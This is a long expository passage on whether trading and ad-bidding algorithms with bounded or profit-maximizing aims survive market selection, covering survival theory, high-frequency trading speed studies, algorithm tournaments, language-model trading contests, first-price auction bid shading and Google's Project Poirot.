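Halving the best stake keeps three-quarters of the growth, while doubling it eliminates the growth entirely. A trader who stakes 40 percent falls behind faster than one who never bets. Smaller errors do less harm, and stakes of 10 and 30 percent produce almost the same growth. In this example, selection removes an algorithm that bets far too much but takes hundreds of rounds to shrink one that bets somewhat too little.

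Average wealth at a 40 percent stake grows by 8 percent a round because a few lucky bettors become very rich. In 1991, Bradford De Long and colleagues argued that reckless traders could thrive as a group because of such winners, even though most of the traders fail. Blume and Easley reply that this can happen only if the number of traders is infinite. In any finite group, even the lucky traders eventually fall behind, and the group's share of wealth goes to zero.

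In a market, traders' own bets set the odds. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, summarize their 1992 finding that a single trader ends up with all the wealth if its rule for saving and investing always gives the highest expected growth in wealth share. One such rule is to divide investments among the possible outcomes according to their true probabilities and save at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else. Rational traders who prefer a different balance of risk and return can lose everything to traders whose rules no rational trader would choose.

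Attitudes to risk matter less in complete markets, where traders can bet separately on every possible outcome. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, found that if total resources stay within fixed limits, survival depends only on patience and accurate beliefs. In the simplest case, each trader has a survival index:

ln(discount factor) − distance of the trader's beliefs from the truth

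Any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes. Suppose an event happens 60 percent of the time. A trader who thinks the chance is 50 percent has a distance of 0.020 and, with a discount factor of 0.99, an index of −0.030. A trader with perfectly accurate beliefs but a discount factor of 0.96 has an index of −0.041, so the second trader vanishes.

These proofs assume that every trader always prefers more consumption to less. They therefore show that a cautious maximizer can survive, but they don't cover a satisficer, which places no value on anything above its target.

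When traders can't bet on every outcome, a mistaken belief can help a trader by making them save more. In an example from Blume and Easley, two traders invest in an asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, but the other wrongly expects the money to triple. The optimist saves more, so the well-informed trader's share of their combined wealth falls from 50 percent in the first period to 12 percent in the sixth and under 2 percent in the eleventh.

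Profit maximization can also cause a firm to fail. In a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, firms that maximize the expected value of dividends pay out everything above a certain reserve. A long enough run of losses will use up any fixed reserve, so all of these firms eventually fail. Firms that keep more of their earnings have a chance of surviving indefinitely. After a long time, nearly all the survivors are firms that did not maximize profit.

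Differences in information can drive selection much faster than overly cautious betting does. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) ran small betting markets among copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8. One agent saw a hidden bit (a 0 or 1) exactly, while two others saw it through noisy sensors, one wrong 10 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. After 40 rounds, the best-informed agent held at least 99.9 percent of the wealth in all five runs.

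In theory, the agent with the 10 percent error rate should fall from half of the pair's combined wealth to a tenth in about seven rounds, compared with 431 rounds for the bettor who stakes 10 percent. The comparison is rough because the bets differ, and Qian varied the agents' information, not their aims. Large stakes can also be dangerous. In a separate market, two agents with identical information should have finished equally rich, but in some runs one bet everything on a losing outcome and could not recover.

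All of this requires winners to reinvest and grow, which the Aggressive firms in the E-mini barely did.

### When survival depends on relative profit

A firm may not need a large profit to survive if its rivals do worse. Schaffer uses the term "spiteful behaviour" for a firm giving up some profit to cost its rivals more. Such a firm is less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

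The secret bonus in the quantity example has this effect, lowering firm 1's profit from 0.111 to 0.095 and firm 2's from 0.111 to 0.069. Both firms have the same margin, so as long as it is positive, the firm that sells more earns more. If only the more profitable firm survived each round, the pressure to sell more would continue until each firm sold 1/2 and neither made any profit.

Judging firms by relative profit also changes which aim does better in price competition. The firm that raised its price to 0.714 earned slightly more than before, but its rival gained more and finished ahead, 0.460 to 0.446. The firm that cut its price to 0.6 earned less than before but finished ahead of its rival, 0.435 to 0.423. An aggressive aim therefore does better than a soft one if survival depends on beating a rival, but worse if it depends on a firm's own profit.

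Spite requires market power, because a trader too small to move the price hurts only itself by trading more than is profitable. Whether spite helps a firm also depends on its investors. It can help if they move their money to whichever firm earned most, but not if they fund any firm that covers its costs, since coming second then does no harm.

### When a bounded aim loses, ties or wins

A firm that limits its quantity loses to a rival that can take the sales it gives up. If firm 1 never sells more than 1/4 in the quantity example, a profit-seeking firm 2 sells 3/8. Firm 1 earns 0.094 and firm 2 earns 0.141. Where firms grow by reinvesting, that gap compounds. A fixed profit target creates a similar disadvantage if the program stops trading once it reaches the target while its rivals keep building up capital.

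The two types tie when the limit never binds. In the quantity example, a cap of 1/3 or more changes nothing against a profit-seeking rival, since both firms would sell 1/3 anyway. An algorithm facing the 60 percent bet gives up no growth by refusing to stake more than 20 percent of its wealth. A firm with a bounded aim can also survive on a lower profit if it covers its costs and doesn't depend on outside investors who compare it with other firms.

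A bounded aim can even do better than maximizing. Halpern, Heller and Winter (2022), in *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, study players who treat a range of payoffs as equally good, including satisficers who don't distinguish between payoffs above a target. Suppose both firms in the quantity example have a profit target of 0.125. If each sells 1/4, the margin is 1/2 and each earns exactly 0.125, more than the 0.111 that two maximizers each earn. Either could earn 0.141 by selling 3/8, but neither values the extra profit.

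If firm 1's owner replaces its program with a maximizer, the firm earns the 0.141 only briefly. Firm 2's profit drops to 0.094, below its target, so it starts adjusting its sales to earn more. Both firms end up selling 1/3 and earning 0.111, which leaves firm 1's owner worse off than before the switch. A profit target stops restraining a firm when its profit falls short, unlike a cap on quantity, which stays in force even while a rival exploits it.

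The same target can also support aggressive behaviour. If firm 1 is a satisficer that starts out selling 1/2 and firm 2 is a maximizer that sells 1/4, firm 1 earns exactly its target of 0.125, twice what firm 2 earns, and has no reason to cut back. A maximizer in firm 1's place would reduce its sales to 3/8, and the two firms would move towards earning 0.111 each. Halpern and colleagues find more generally that in games like this one, a coarse aim works as a threat when only one player has it and as a promise of restraint when both do.

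These gains require rivals to know about the target, or to have a good chance of finding out. Halpern and colleagues show that if that chance is close to zero, coarse aims lead only to outcomes that ordinary maximizers could also reach. Coarse aims also bring no advantage when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Two firms racing to trade against the same stale quote are close to that case, because any shares one leaves go to the other.

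## Is it the aim, or only speed and capital?

The Aggressive firms in the E-mini earned more per day than the Passive ones, but they may also have had faster connections, better forecasts and more money. These advantages tend to come together, because a firm that wants more profit has more reason to pay for speed. Even a complete record of a firm's trades can't show how much of its return came from its aim.

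A clean test would run two copies of one program with the same latency, capital, data and forecasts, and change only the objective. One copy would try to maximize profit, and the other would stop at a daily profit target. Their owners would reinvest profits by the same rule and not change the code. Luck decides many single contests, so the test would also need many repetitions against different mixes of rivals. The available studies hold only some of these conditions fixed.

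### Speed rank in Swedish shares

Baron and colleagues followed their E-mini work with a study of Swedish shares, released as a working paper in 2017 and published in 2019. Their data cover trades in 25 large stocks, on exchanges and in dark pools, from 2010 to 2014. The data include the names of the trading firms, 16 of which were HFTs.

Baron and colleagues measured latency by how quickly a firm traded again after someone accepted its standing offer. The exchange notifies the firm directly of the first trade, and the firm may then accept someone else's standing offer in the same stock. They timed the gap between the two trades whenever it was under a second. A firm's latency for the month was the gap that only one in a thousand of its responses beat.

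The fastest firm's latency fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. The average for the five fastest firms started above 1,280 microseconds and came close to the leader's by 2014. The average for all HFTs stayed near 25 milliseconds, so the slower ones were not speeding up as a group.

| Speed rank among HFTs | Estimated revenue per day |
|---|---|
| Outside the top five | 10,894 kronor (about $1,400) |
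| Second to fifth | 26,345 kronor (about $3,400) |
| Fastest | 50,984 kronor (about $6,500) |

These estimates allow for differences in order aggressiveness, holding time and inventory. Each step up the table has a standard error about half its size, so the ranking is more certain than the amounts. Once the estimate included a firm's rank, its latency in microseconds no longer clearly mattered, as one would expect if the winner of each race takes the whole prize, however narrow the win. Faster firms traded much more but didn't reliably earn more per krona traded, so they seem to have won more trades without winning more profitable ones.

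Speed still leaves most of the differences in revenue unexplained. Latency, speed rank and the calendar month together account for about 17 percent of the variation in firms' monthly revenue. Adding order aggressiveness, holding time and inventory raises this to 26 percent. Luck can't explain all of the rest, because firms that did well one month tended to do well the next. Forecasting skill, capital and aims could all contribute to these lasting differences, but the study didn't measure aims.

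Order aggressiveness had little effect on earnings once speed was held fixed. A firm whose share of liquidity-taking volume was about 26 percentage points higher earned an estimated 5,481 kronor more per day, with a standard error of 3,865. The gap between the fastest firm and the slow ones is about 40,000 kronor. Some of what Aggressive firms earned in the E-mini may therefore have been a return on speed.

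### What happened when firms changed rank

Good programmers could make a firm both fast and profitable, so Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions, in March 2011 and September 2012, when Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange offered a faster colocation service. Three firms moved up the speed ranking around these dates and four moved down.

| Average per firm | Moved up: before | Moved up: after | Moved down: before | Moved down: after |
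|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day (kronor) | 9,537 | 52,770 | 31,557 | 32,811 |
| Volume per day (million kronor) | 416 | 537 | 449 | 398 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.47 | 1.68 | 5.50 | 4.70 |

The firms that moved up gained about 42,000 kronor a day relative to those that moved down, a difference of roughly three standard errors, judging by the variation within each group. This comparison separates the effect of speed from that of aim better than the first one did, because each firm presumably had the same aim before and after the upgrade. If so, speed itself raised revenue.

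However, the upgrades were optional, and a firm that bought one might have improved its code in the same month. Seven firms is also a very small sample, and Baron and colleagues call the result suggestive. The Sharpe ratios are another reason not to attribute everything to speed, because after the upgrades the firms that had lost rank still earned far more for the risk they took than the firms that had gained rank.

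Capital is harder to separate from aims, but it doesn't seem to have been scarce at the largest firms. Baron and colleagues collected the public accounts of five high-frequency trading firms. In 2014, Virtu's trading revenue was $685 million, or 135 percent of its shareholders' equity, and it kept 40 percent of that revenue after trading, data and equipment costs. A firm with such margins can pay for its own expansion. Costs that don't depend on the number of trades, including technology, took 18 percent of trading revenue at Virtu, 23 percent at KCG and 27 percent at Flow Traders, a Dutch firm. KCG had about twice Virtu's revenue, so the share spent on technology didn't rise with size. This makes it less likely that the cost of speed cancels out the higher revenue of fast firms, at least among firms large enough to publish accounts.

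In their second month in a stock, new entrants were about 135 milliseconds slower than established HFTs and earned less. They were also several times as likely to stop trading the stock on any given day. Slowness could explain the lower earnings and more frequent exits, but inexperience would produce the same pattern.

### Winners with limits

Successful firms restrain themselves in some ways. HFTs in Sweden, like those in the E-mini, kept their total positions within sharp limits. Virtu told investors before its stock market listing that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days, which would be hard to achieve with a few large bets. Across the Swedish sample, an increase of one standard deviation in a firm's maximum position relative to its daily volume went with 21,008 kronor less revenue per day.

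That last result follows partly from how the measure is calculated. It divides a firm's largest position by its volume, so a firm that trades more scores lower even with the same position limit, and firms that trade more also tend to earn more. As in the E-mini, a position limit also does little to cap a day's profit. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that the firm that takes the most risk wins, but it doesn't show that a program with a profit target can keep up.

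XTX Markets, a London firm, is a well-known example of a trading firm that grew without focusing on being the fastest. It relied on statistical price forecasts and argued publicly against competition on speed. It stood to gain from this argument, because a market with fewer speed races favours the best forecasters. Its growth suggests that prediction can substitute for some speed, but a forecasting program may pursue profit as relentlessly as a sniping program.

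### Does speed pay takers more than providers?

Speed helped both sides of the trade in Sweden. When an HFT firm outside the five fastest took liquidity, the price moved 3.96 basis points in its favour over the next ten seconds. For firms ranked second to fifth in speed, it moved another 0.65 basis points. Takers also pay half the spread, which averaged about 3.7 basis points in these stocks at the end of 2014. That left the slower firms with roughly 0.25 basis points and the faster ones with about 0.9, so a small improvement in timing could more than triple a taker's margin.

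Liquidity providers outside the five fastest firms roughly broke even after ten seconds, before fees and rebates. Those ranked second to fifth earned about 0.48 basis points more, presumably because they cancelled more of their stale quotes in time. Being the fastest firm added another 0.34 basis points for a taker but only 0.06 for a provider.

This last comparison is the best evidence in the study that what an algorithm tries to do affects how much it gains from speed. If first place is worth more to takers, a program whose objective leads it to take liquidity has more to gain from getting there. But the difference between 0.34 and 0.06 is only slightly larger than its standard error, and another test in the study points the other way. After a large move in share index futures, the five fastest firms were 0.8 percentage points more likely than slower HFTs to take liquidity in the direction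 of the move, and 1.5 points less likely to be caught on the wrong side of it. Both tests also concern how aggressive the orders were rather than what the algorithms were aiming for.

### Contests at equal speed

A simulated market can remove the effect of speed. In 1990 and 1991, the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, ran a tournament among 30 trading programs. According to a page in the archive of CRA, an association of computing researchers, trading alternated between two steps. In the first, all traders posted bids and offers simultaneously. In the second, the traders with the highest bid and the lowest offer could trade with each other. A program therefore gained no advantage by computing its bid faster.

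*Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) found that a simple rule of thumb significantly outperformed programs that forecast prices statistically, optimized explicitly or learned from experience. This winning program, written by the economist Todd Kaplan, waited while other traders narrowed the gap between bids and offers, then took the deal. It looked passive for most of the session but behaved more like a liquidity taker than a provider.

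The result shows that code written to maximize profit may earn less than a rule that doesn't calculate a maximum, for instance because the optimizer's model of the other traders is wrong. A program's stated objective is therefore a poor guide to how well it will compete. The result doesn't favour modest aims, however, because Kaplan wanted to win as much as anyone.

The waiting rule also depends on the presence of other kinds of traders. Miller, Palmer and Rust reported that, with a mixed field, the market captured nearly 100 percent of the possible gains from trade. But a strategy like this can spread by beating its rivals until it has none left to exploit. If every program waited, nobody would name a price, and the session could end with profitable trades undone.

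Later contests confirmed that the winner depends on which algorithms compete. Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, tested Adaptive-Aggressive (AA), which researchers had considered the best published trading algorithm for more than a decade. "Aggressive" refers to its pricing, as it varies how much profit per trade it will give up for a better chance of trading. AA's reputation rested on fewer than 30,000 simulated sessions. Snashall and Cliff ran more than a million, covering every possible mix of AA and its rivals, and found that AA consistently lost to GDX, a program IBM had published in 2002.

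Whether AA won in a particular market depended on the proportions of the programs trading in it. An earlier thesis by Daniel Vach had reported this, and Cliff had confirmed it with over 3.4 million sessions. In Cliff's tests, AA also did worse overall than Shaver, a program that improves on the best price by a penny whenever it can do so without a loss.

How fast a type of algorithm loses share depends on the mix of algorithms in the market, because its growth relative to its rivals changes with that mix. If a type outgrew its rivals when it had less than 40 percent of the market and lagged behind them when it had more, its share would settle at 40 percent. An observer who measured it while it was falling from 60 to 50 percent might wrongly predict that it would disappear.

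Aggressive programs can also damage each other. In one game at the 2003 Trading Agent Competition, programs managed a supply chain and had to decide how many components to buy at the start. *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, reports that early evidence suggested the entrants were all heading for losses. Their group at the University of Michigan entered a program with an opening strategy designed to neutralize its rivals' aggressive buying. Here too, the profit from aggressive play depended on what the other programs did.

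These simulations removed differences in speed, but they compared methods rather than aims. A tournament rewards profit, so every entrant has a reason to submit a program designed to maximize it.

### Language models with real money

Since late 2025, several organizations have let language models trade under equal conditions. Nof1, an American AI research lab, ran the first season of its Alpha Arena contest for 17 days in October and November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures, with leverage of up to 20 times their money. All had the same data and instructions, which told them to maximize profit, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*.

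Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won with a gain of 22 percent, and DeepSeek v3.1 came second with 5 percent. The other four lost heavily, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came last. Reports differ on the size of some losses. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31 percent according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a review of both seasons, but 42 percent according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

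Qwen, the winner, made only 43 trades, compared with 238 by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and spent much of the time holding nothing. Yet it paid the most in fees, $1,654 to Gemini's $1,331, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. That is about $38 a trade for Qwen and $6 for Gemini, so if both paid similar rates, Qwen's average trade was almost seven times as large. Its victory could be evidence for either patience or big bets.

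It could also have been luck. On 27 October, about a week before the contest ended, both Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money. If the contest had stopped then, DeepSeek would have finished with a gain of about 100 percent instead of 5 percent.

The second contest, Season 1.5, came closer to testing aims. From 20 November to early December 2025, eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology shares. Each model ran four accounts of $10,000, one for each set of instructions, so the eight models traded $320,000 in total. According to ForkLog, the first set of instructions was a baseline, another emphasized preserving capital, a third let the model see its rivals' results and its own rank, and the last required high leverage in every trade. The same model could therefore compete with equal capital under cautious and bold instructions.

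Only 6 of the 32 accounts made money, and together the accounts lost about a third of their value. xAI's Grok 4.20 did best. It gained 34.59 percent when it could see its rank and averaged 12.11 percent across its four accounts, so the other three averaged about 4.6 percent. In the accounts that showed rankings, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Sina notes that the contest results don't establish whether Grok traded so little because it saw the rankings or because of market conditions.

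Each model had only one account per instruction, so a single good trade could determine which instruction looked best. The instructions also differed more in risk and information than in the goal, and none of the four modes required a model to stop once it had earned a certain amount.

A profitable winner in a trading contest is weak evidence of skill. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests for AI models, according to a Bloomberg News article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model was profitable in only two. If each of eight models independently had a 30 percent chance of making money by luck, at least one would do so in 94 percent of contests. Models that trade the same assets tend to win and lose together, so the true figure would be lower, but profitable winners would still be common.

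Newer models may trade much better than those of 2025. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a test that began in April 2026 and puts American and Chinese models under identical conditions. Nof1 plans longer contests that vary the models' information and reasoning time, but not their goals.

A test of goals would have to be large. The six returns in Alpha Arena's first season had a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. If accounts with two different goals varied that much, detecting a five-point difference between them at two standard errors would take about 380 accounts for each goal, or $7.6 million in total at $10,000 an account. Using one model throughout and running the accounts in pairs at the same time would remove some of the noise, so fewer accounts would be needed.

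## Overbidding and underbidding in first-price ad auctions

Trading records rarely show what a trade was worth to the trader, so it is hard to tell how far an algorithm's orders were from the best ones. In ad auctions, this gap can sometimes be measured. A bidder in a second-price auction does best by bidding what an impression is worth to it, so its bids reveal that value. If the exchange then switches to first-price rules, researchers can check whether the same bidder lowers its bids, as it should.

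### The best bid when the winner pays its own bid

A bidder in a first-price auction who values an impression at v and bids b has an expected profit of

(v − b) × W(b)

where W(b) is the chance that b is the highest bid. The best amount of shading depends on how rivals bid.

Suppose there are two bidders, and each one's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If one always bids half its value, the other, with value v, wins with a bid of b whenever its rival's value is below 2b. For bids up to 1/2, the chance of that is 2b, so the expected profit is (v − b) × 2b. This is zero at b = 0 and b = v and peaks halfway between, at b = v/2. When both bidders bid half their value, therefore, neither can gain by changing. A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4, wins 80 percent of the time and has an expected profit of 0.32. A bid of 0.5 would win every time but earn only 0.3.

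Bidders shade their bids less when they face more competitors. With n bidders of this kind, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n of value, so ten bidders would each bid 90 percent of their value.

In the two-bidder case, the average price is the same under first-price and second-price rules. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so a first-price winner who bids half its value pays 1/3 on average. Under second-price rules, the winner pays the lower value, which also averages 1/3. Economists call the general version of this result the revenue equivalence theorem. But if both bidders keep bidding their full values after a switch to first-price rules, the average price doubles to 2/3. If only one switches to bidding half its value, the average price rises by 63 percent, to 0.54.

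### Winning more auctions and earning less

The next table shows how different bidding rules perform against a rival who always bids half its value. Spending and profit are averages per auction, including auctions the bidder loses.

| The bidder offers | Auctions won | Spending | Profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of value | 25% | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.229 |
| 50% of value | 50% | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
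| 60% of value | 58% | 0.231 | 0.154 | 0.139 |
| 100% of value | 75% | 0.458 | 0 | 0.083 |

The full-value bidder wins three auctions in four, losing only when its value is less than half its rival's, but it earns nothing. Its rival wins the other quarter and earns 0.083 per auction, half of what each would earn if both shaded their bids. The rival can't do better, because bidding half its value is also the best response to someone who bids full value.

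An advertiser who counts impressions would move money to the full-value bidder, while one who compares profits would move it to the bidder that shades its bids. A buying platform's interests may differ from its clients'. If it charges them a fixed percentage of their spending, it earns 5.5 times as much in fees from the full-value bidder as from the shading bidder.

As in the quantity example, slight overbidding can help a bidder if survival depends on relative profit. A bidder who offers 60 percent of its value gives up some profit but finishes ahead of its rival. Underbidding has no such benefit here, because a bidder who offers only a quarter of its value earns less and also falls far behind.

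### Prices after publishers switched

*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) studied publishers on the ad exchange Xandr, formerly AppNexus, that switched to first-price auctions on different dates. The data include each bidder's daily spending and number of impressions at each publisher, but not individual bids. For each of four switches, the paper compared the change in average price with the change at publishers that had not yet switched.

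Bidders had fair warning. Publishers told the buying platforms about the change in advance, and each bid request stated which rule applied. Prices still jumped by about 35 to 75 percent the day after a switch. A July 2026 revision of the study adds a second method, which gives more weight to comparison publishers whose earlier prices had moved like those of the switching ones. Its estimates are lower:

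| Switch | Publishers switching | Rise the next day, first method | Rise after a week, second method | When the rise faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | 73% | 43% | Not within 60 days |
| September 2019 | 44 | 34% | 25% | After about 60 to 70 days |
| April 2020 | 15 | 41% | 25% | After 30 days (first method) or 15 weeks (second) |
| June 2020 | 1 | 63% | No clear rise | After about 30 days (first method) |

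We would expect a temporary rise if many bidders shaded their bids too little at first and then learned. The timing is less certain than the jump. After the April 2020 switch, even the first method shows the price rise returning after two months and then disappearing again. After the September 2019 switch, prices rose somewhat after ten weeks in some versions of the analysis, and Goke and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. The June 2020 result is based on a single publisher.

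Some bidders adjusted much faster than others. Many advertisers used Xandr's bidding algorithm, which appears in the data as one bidder. Xandr had coordinated the switch, so its algorithm was presumably better prepared. After the 2017 switch, the price this bidder paid rose by 39 percent, and the rise was no longer statistically significant after six days. Other bidders paid 84 percent more, and their increase lasted the full 60 days. The Xandr bidder also had the smaller increase in two of the three later switches.

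Bidders' size was a poor predictor of their sophistication. Prices rose least for medium-sized bidders and most for small ones, although Goke and colleagues had expected the largest spenders to shade their bids best.

### The same ads before and after

Average prices can fall because bidders learn or because different bidders take part. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, separated these explanations by following individual ads through a switch in early 2019. They used 19 million bids by four large buying platforms for 11 ads, all for the same position on one publisher's site, from one month before the switch to three months after.

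Bids fell by only about 5 percent on average, and the cost per impression rose by about 35 percent. The higher cost doesn't prove that these bidders overbid, since their rivals might have become more competitive. Alcobendas and Zeithammer therefore asked what an impression would have to be worth for each bid to make sense against the competing bids at the time.

Suppose a $1.00 bid wins 20 percent of auctions and a $0.90 bid would win 15 percent. A bidder who sensibly prefers the higher bid must value the impression at x, where

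0.20 × (x − 1.00) > 0.15 × (x − 0.90)

so x must be more than $1.30. If the same bidder offered $1.00 for this impression under second-price rules, it is now bidding as though the impression had become at least 30 percent more valuable. It probably hasn't, in which case the bidder isn't shading enough.

For the average ad, the implied value was at least 30 percent higher than before the switch, and this gap showed no downward trend over three months. The gap does not measure how much bids were too high, and it depends on the earlier values being right. Alcobendas and Zeithammer found insufficient shading for 8 of the 11 ads. When they used each ad's highest weekly average bid before the switch as its value, five ads still had implied values at least 10 percent too high throughout, and two more did for over half of the period.

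The value of these impressions could have risen at the switch, but a seasonal rise would have been gradual, and bids showed no general upward trend afterwards. Bidders might also have raised their bids because they expected later impressions to cost more. In that case they should have bought fewer impressions, but for two months they bought about twice as many as before.

Alcobendas and Zeithammer chose 11 ads that ran continuously for four months. Such ads are unusual, so the results may not apply to the whole market. Prices across the publisher's site returned to their old level after about five weeks, but these 11 ads kept costing more. Something other than better bidding on long-running ads must have brought the overall price down. For example, platforms may have shaded their bids better on new ads or moved some of their spending to other publishers.

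### Was it selection or learning?

Selection would have had to be extremely fast to explain the fall in prices. Suppose bidders who didn't shade began with half the market, and the price rise was proportional to their share. Selection alone would have to cut that share to 5 percent in 60 days to remove nine-tenths of the rise. In the selection equation, s would be about 1.5 a month, more than 70 times the rate at which Aggressive firms gained on Passive ones in the E-mini.

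Such speed is possible in advertising, where a client can move a budget in a day. In the week after the 2017 switch, some bidders stopped spending at the affected publishers and others spent more than three times as much as the week before. But Goke and colleagues did not relate these changes to how well each bidder shaded its bids, so the changes are not evidence that good shaders took business from bad ones.

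The Xandr bidder seems to have shaded its bids heavily after the April 2020 switch, and it lost share. It bought 80 percent fewer impressions from the publishers involved, while those publishers sold 30 percent fewer impressions overall, so its share fell from 3.5 percent to about 1 percent. The average price it paid rose by 68 percent, more than for other bidders. Goke and colleagues suggest that it shaded so much that it won only the impressions it valued most. Its owner may not have minded, since it could spend the money elsewhere.

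The 11 long-running ads are also weak evidence of selection in favour of overbidding. Most of them won more auctions after the switch, but the ad with the largest increase had a bidder that shaded enough. That ad won 3.7 times as many auctions in the first month as before the switch, largely because its bidder entered 3.9 times as many. The study also includes only ads that kept running, so it can't show whether platforms that overbid lost clients.

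Learning fits the evidence better, though platforms learned unevenly. The Xandr bidder adjusted in days, whereas some of the largest platforms had not fully adjusted after three months. In the study by Alcobendas and Zeithammer, one platform ran two ads whose implied values moved in opposite directions. One fell from 20 percent above its old level in the first week to 15 percent below it in the ninth. The other rose from 16 percent above its old level in the second week to more than double that level by the tenth. The same company placed both sets of bids, so simply dividing platforms into clever and naive ones can't explain the difference.

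Bidders also had a hard statistical problem. A bidder learns whether its own bid won, but it needs to know how often a lower bid would have won the same impression. Its past low bids are misleading because it made them on impressions that rivals also valued less. If it relied on those bids alone, it would overestimate its chances of winning and shade its bids too much. To get a better estimate, it has to try different bids on similar impressions and accept some losses.

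Exchanges made shading easier by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Kean Wang, a vice president at the advertising technology company Intowow Innovation, argues in *Facing The Cruel Reality Of First-Price Auctions* that this feedback sped up shading and would keep pushing prices down as poorly performing buying platforms are "wiped out from the market". This is a claim about selection, but Wang gives no figures on which platforms closed or how they had bid. Shading can also lower prices only to a limited extent, because if the price of an impression falls to $3, a losing bidder who values it at $5 has a reason to bid more.

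### Project Poirot

The largest known case of a bidder lowering its bids is Google's Project Poirot. Google bid on behalf of advertisers and also ran an ad exchange, AdX. According to Digiday's *How Google took control over online advertising*, Poirot identified exchanges that Google considered risky because of price manipulation, which was costing its buying platform money. Google then cut its bids on rival exchanges by 10 to 40 percent, and eventually by as much as 90 percent.

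Lower bids made sense if an exchange claimed to run second-price auctions but charged winners something closer to their own bids. In the two-bidder example, a bidder who correctly lowers its bid from its full value to half its value wins 50 percent of auctions instead of 75 percent, and its spending falls by 64 percent. An exchange could therefore lose most of a large bidder's spending through ordinary shading. Even a 90 percent cut can be right when competition is weak. In an example from *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020), a bidder values an impression at $10 and the next bid is $1, so its ideal bid is $1.01.

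Rival exchanges say Google had another motive. In an August complaint, OpenX (2025) alleges that Google launched Poirot to preserve AdX's monopoly and concealed it from OpenX despite repeated inquiries. It also alleges that Poirot spared AdX, although AdX was adjusting its own minimum prices to get more from bidders. PubMatic's *Amended Complaint* (2026) describes Poirot as a way to thwart header bidding, in which publishers offer an impression to several exchanges at once. These are accusations by competitors suing Google. But if OpenX is right about AdX, protecting advertisers from manipulated prices can't fully explain the policy, because advertisers could have used the same protection on AdX.

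A bidder can take business from others by bidding less, as Poirot did. Digiday reports that the cuts left AdX well placed to collect the spending that rival exchanges lost. The business came from those exchanges rather than from competing bidders, and the outcome depended on Google owning businesses on both sides of the auction. A small buying platform that cut its bids by 90 percent would mostly have lost auctions.

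### Shading in 2025 and 2026

Bid shading has since become standard, and platforms now compete over how well they do it. In 2020, *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* described it as widespread but little studied. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) treats it as a necessary part of any bidding program for first-price auctions.

*Generative Bid Shading in Real-Time Bidding Advertising* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for Meituan, a Chinese shopping and delivery company. Older programs estimate the chance of winning at each bid, then search for the bid with the highest expected profit. The search usually assumes that profit rises to a single peak and then falls, but on real data the curve can have several peaks, and the search may stop at a low one. Meituan's program instead generates several possible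 discounts for an impression and learns by comparing their estimated profits. Training also rewards it for trying bids whose outcome is uncertain, which helps with the problem of learning from its own past bids.

On a month of Meituan's auctions, the program captured 42 percent of the profit available to a bidder who knew every rival bid in advance. Four older two-step programs captured 20 to 33 percent. Even the best program missed more than half of the possible profit, so one platform could still shade much better than another.

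Meituan then ran the new program on 30 percent of its live traffic for two weeks and compared it with an older one. With the new program, return on investment was 3.4 percent higher and the cost per thousand impressions was 4.1 percent lower. Both programs were designed to maximize profit, so the test compared only their methods. Meituan adopted the new program, which now handles billions of bid requests a day. An owner who runs such tests can replace a weaker bidding program in weeks, long before the company would lose its place in the market by using it.

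## Ad bidders with budgets and cost targets

Most advertisers use an autobidder, software that bids on each impression for them under a budget or cost target. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a 2024 survey by Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues at Google, describes the main kinds. The oldest buys as many clicks as it can within a daily budget. A newer kind buys as many conversions (sales or sign-ups that follow a click) as it can while keeping their average cost at or below a target. A variant sets a minimum return per dollar spent.

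The standard ad bidder's goal is therefore already bounded. It maximizes conversions within its limit, so it is neither a satisficer nor a profit maximizer. Suppose a conversion is worth $35 to an advertiser, who can buy ten at $10 each, ten more at $20, and so on up to $60.

| Program's aim | Conversions | Spending | Average cost | Advertiser's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 30 | $600 | $20 | $450 |
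| Most conversions for $1,000 | 40 | $1,000 | $25 | $400 |
| Most conversions at an average of $30 or less | 50 | $1,500 | $30 | $250 |
| 20 conversions, then stop | 20 | $300 | $15 | $400 |

The program with the $30 target buys far more than the profit maximizer. It pays $50 each for its last ten conversions, losing $15 on each, because the cheap early ones keep the average down. A bidder with a cost target can therefore take impressions away from one that maximizes profit. This advertiser would have to set the target at $20 to get the highest profit. Aggarwal and colleagues note that maximizing profit requires advertisers to put a dollar value on each conversion, which they can find hard to do.

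### How pacing works

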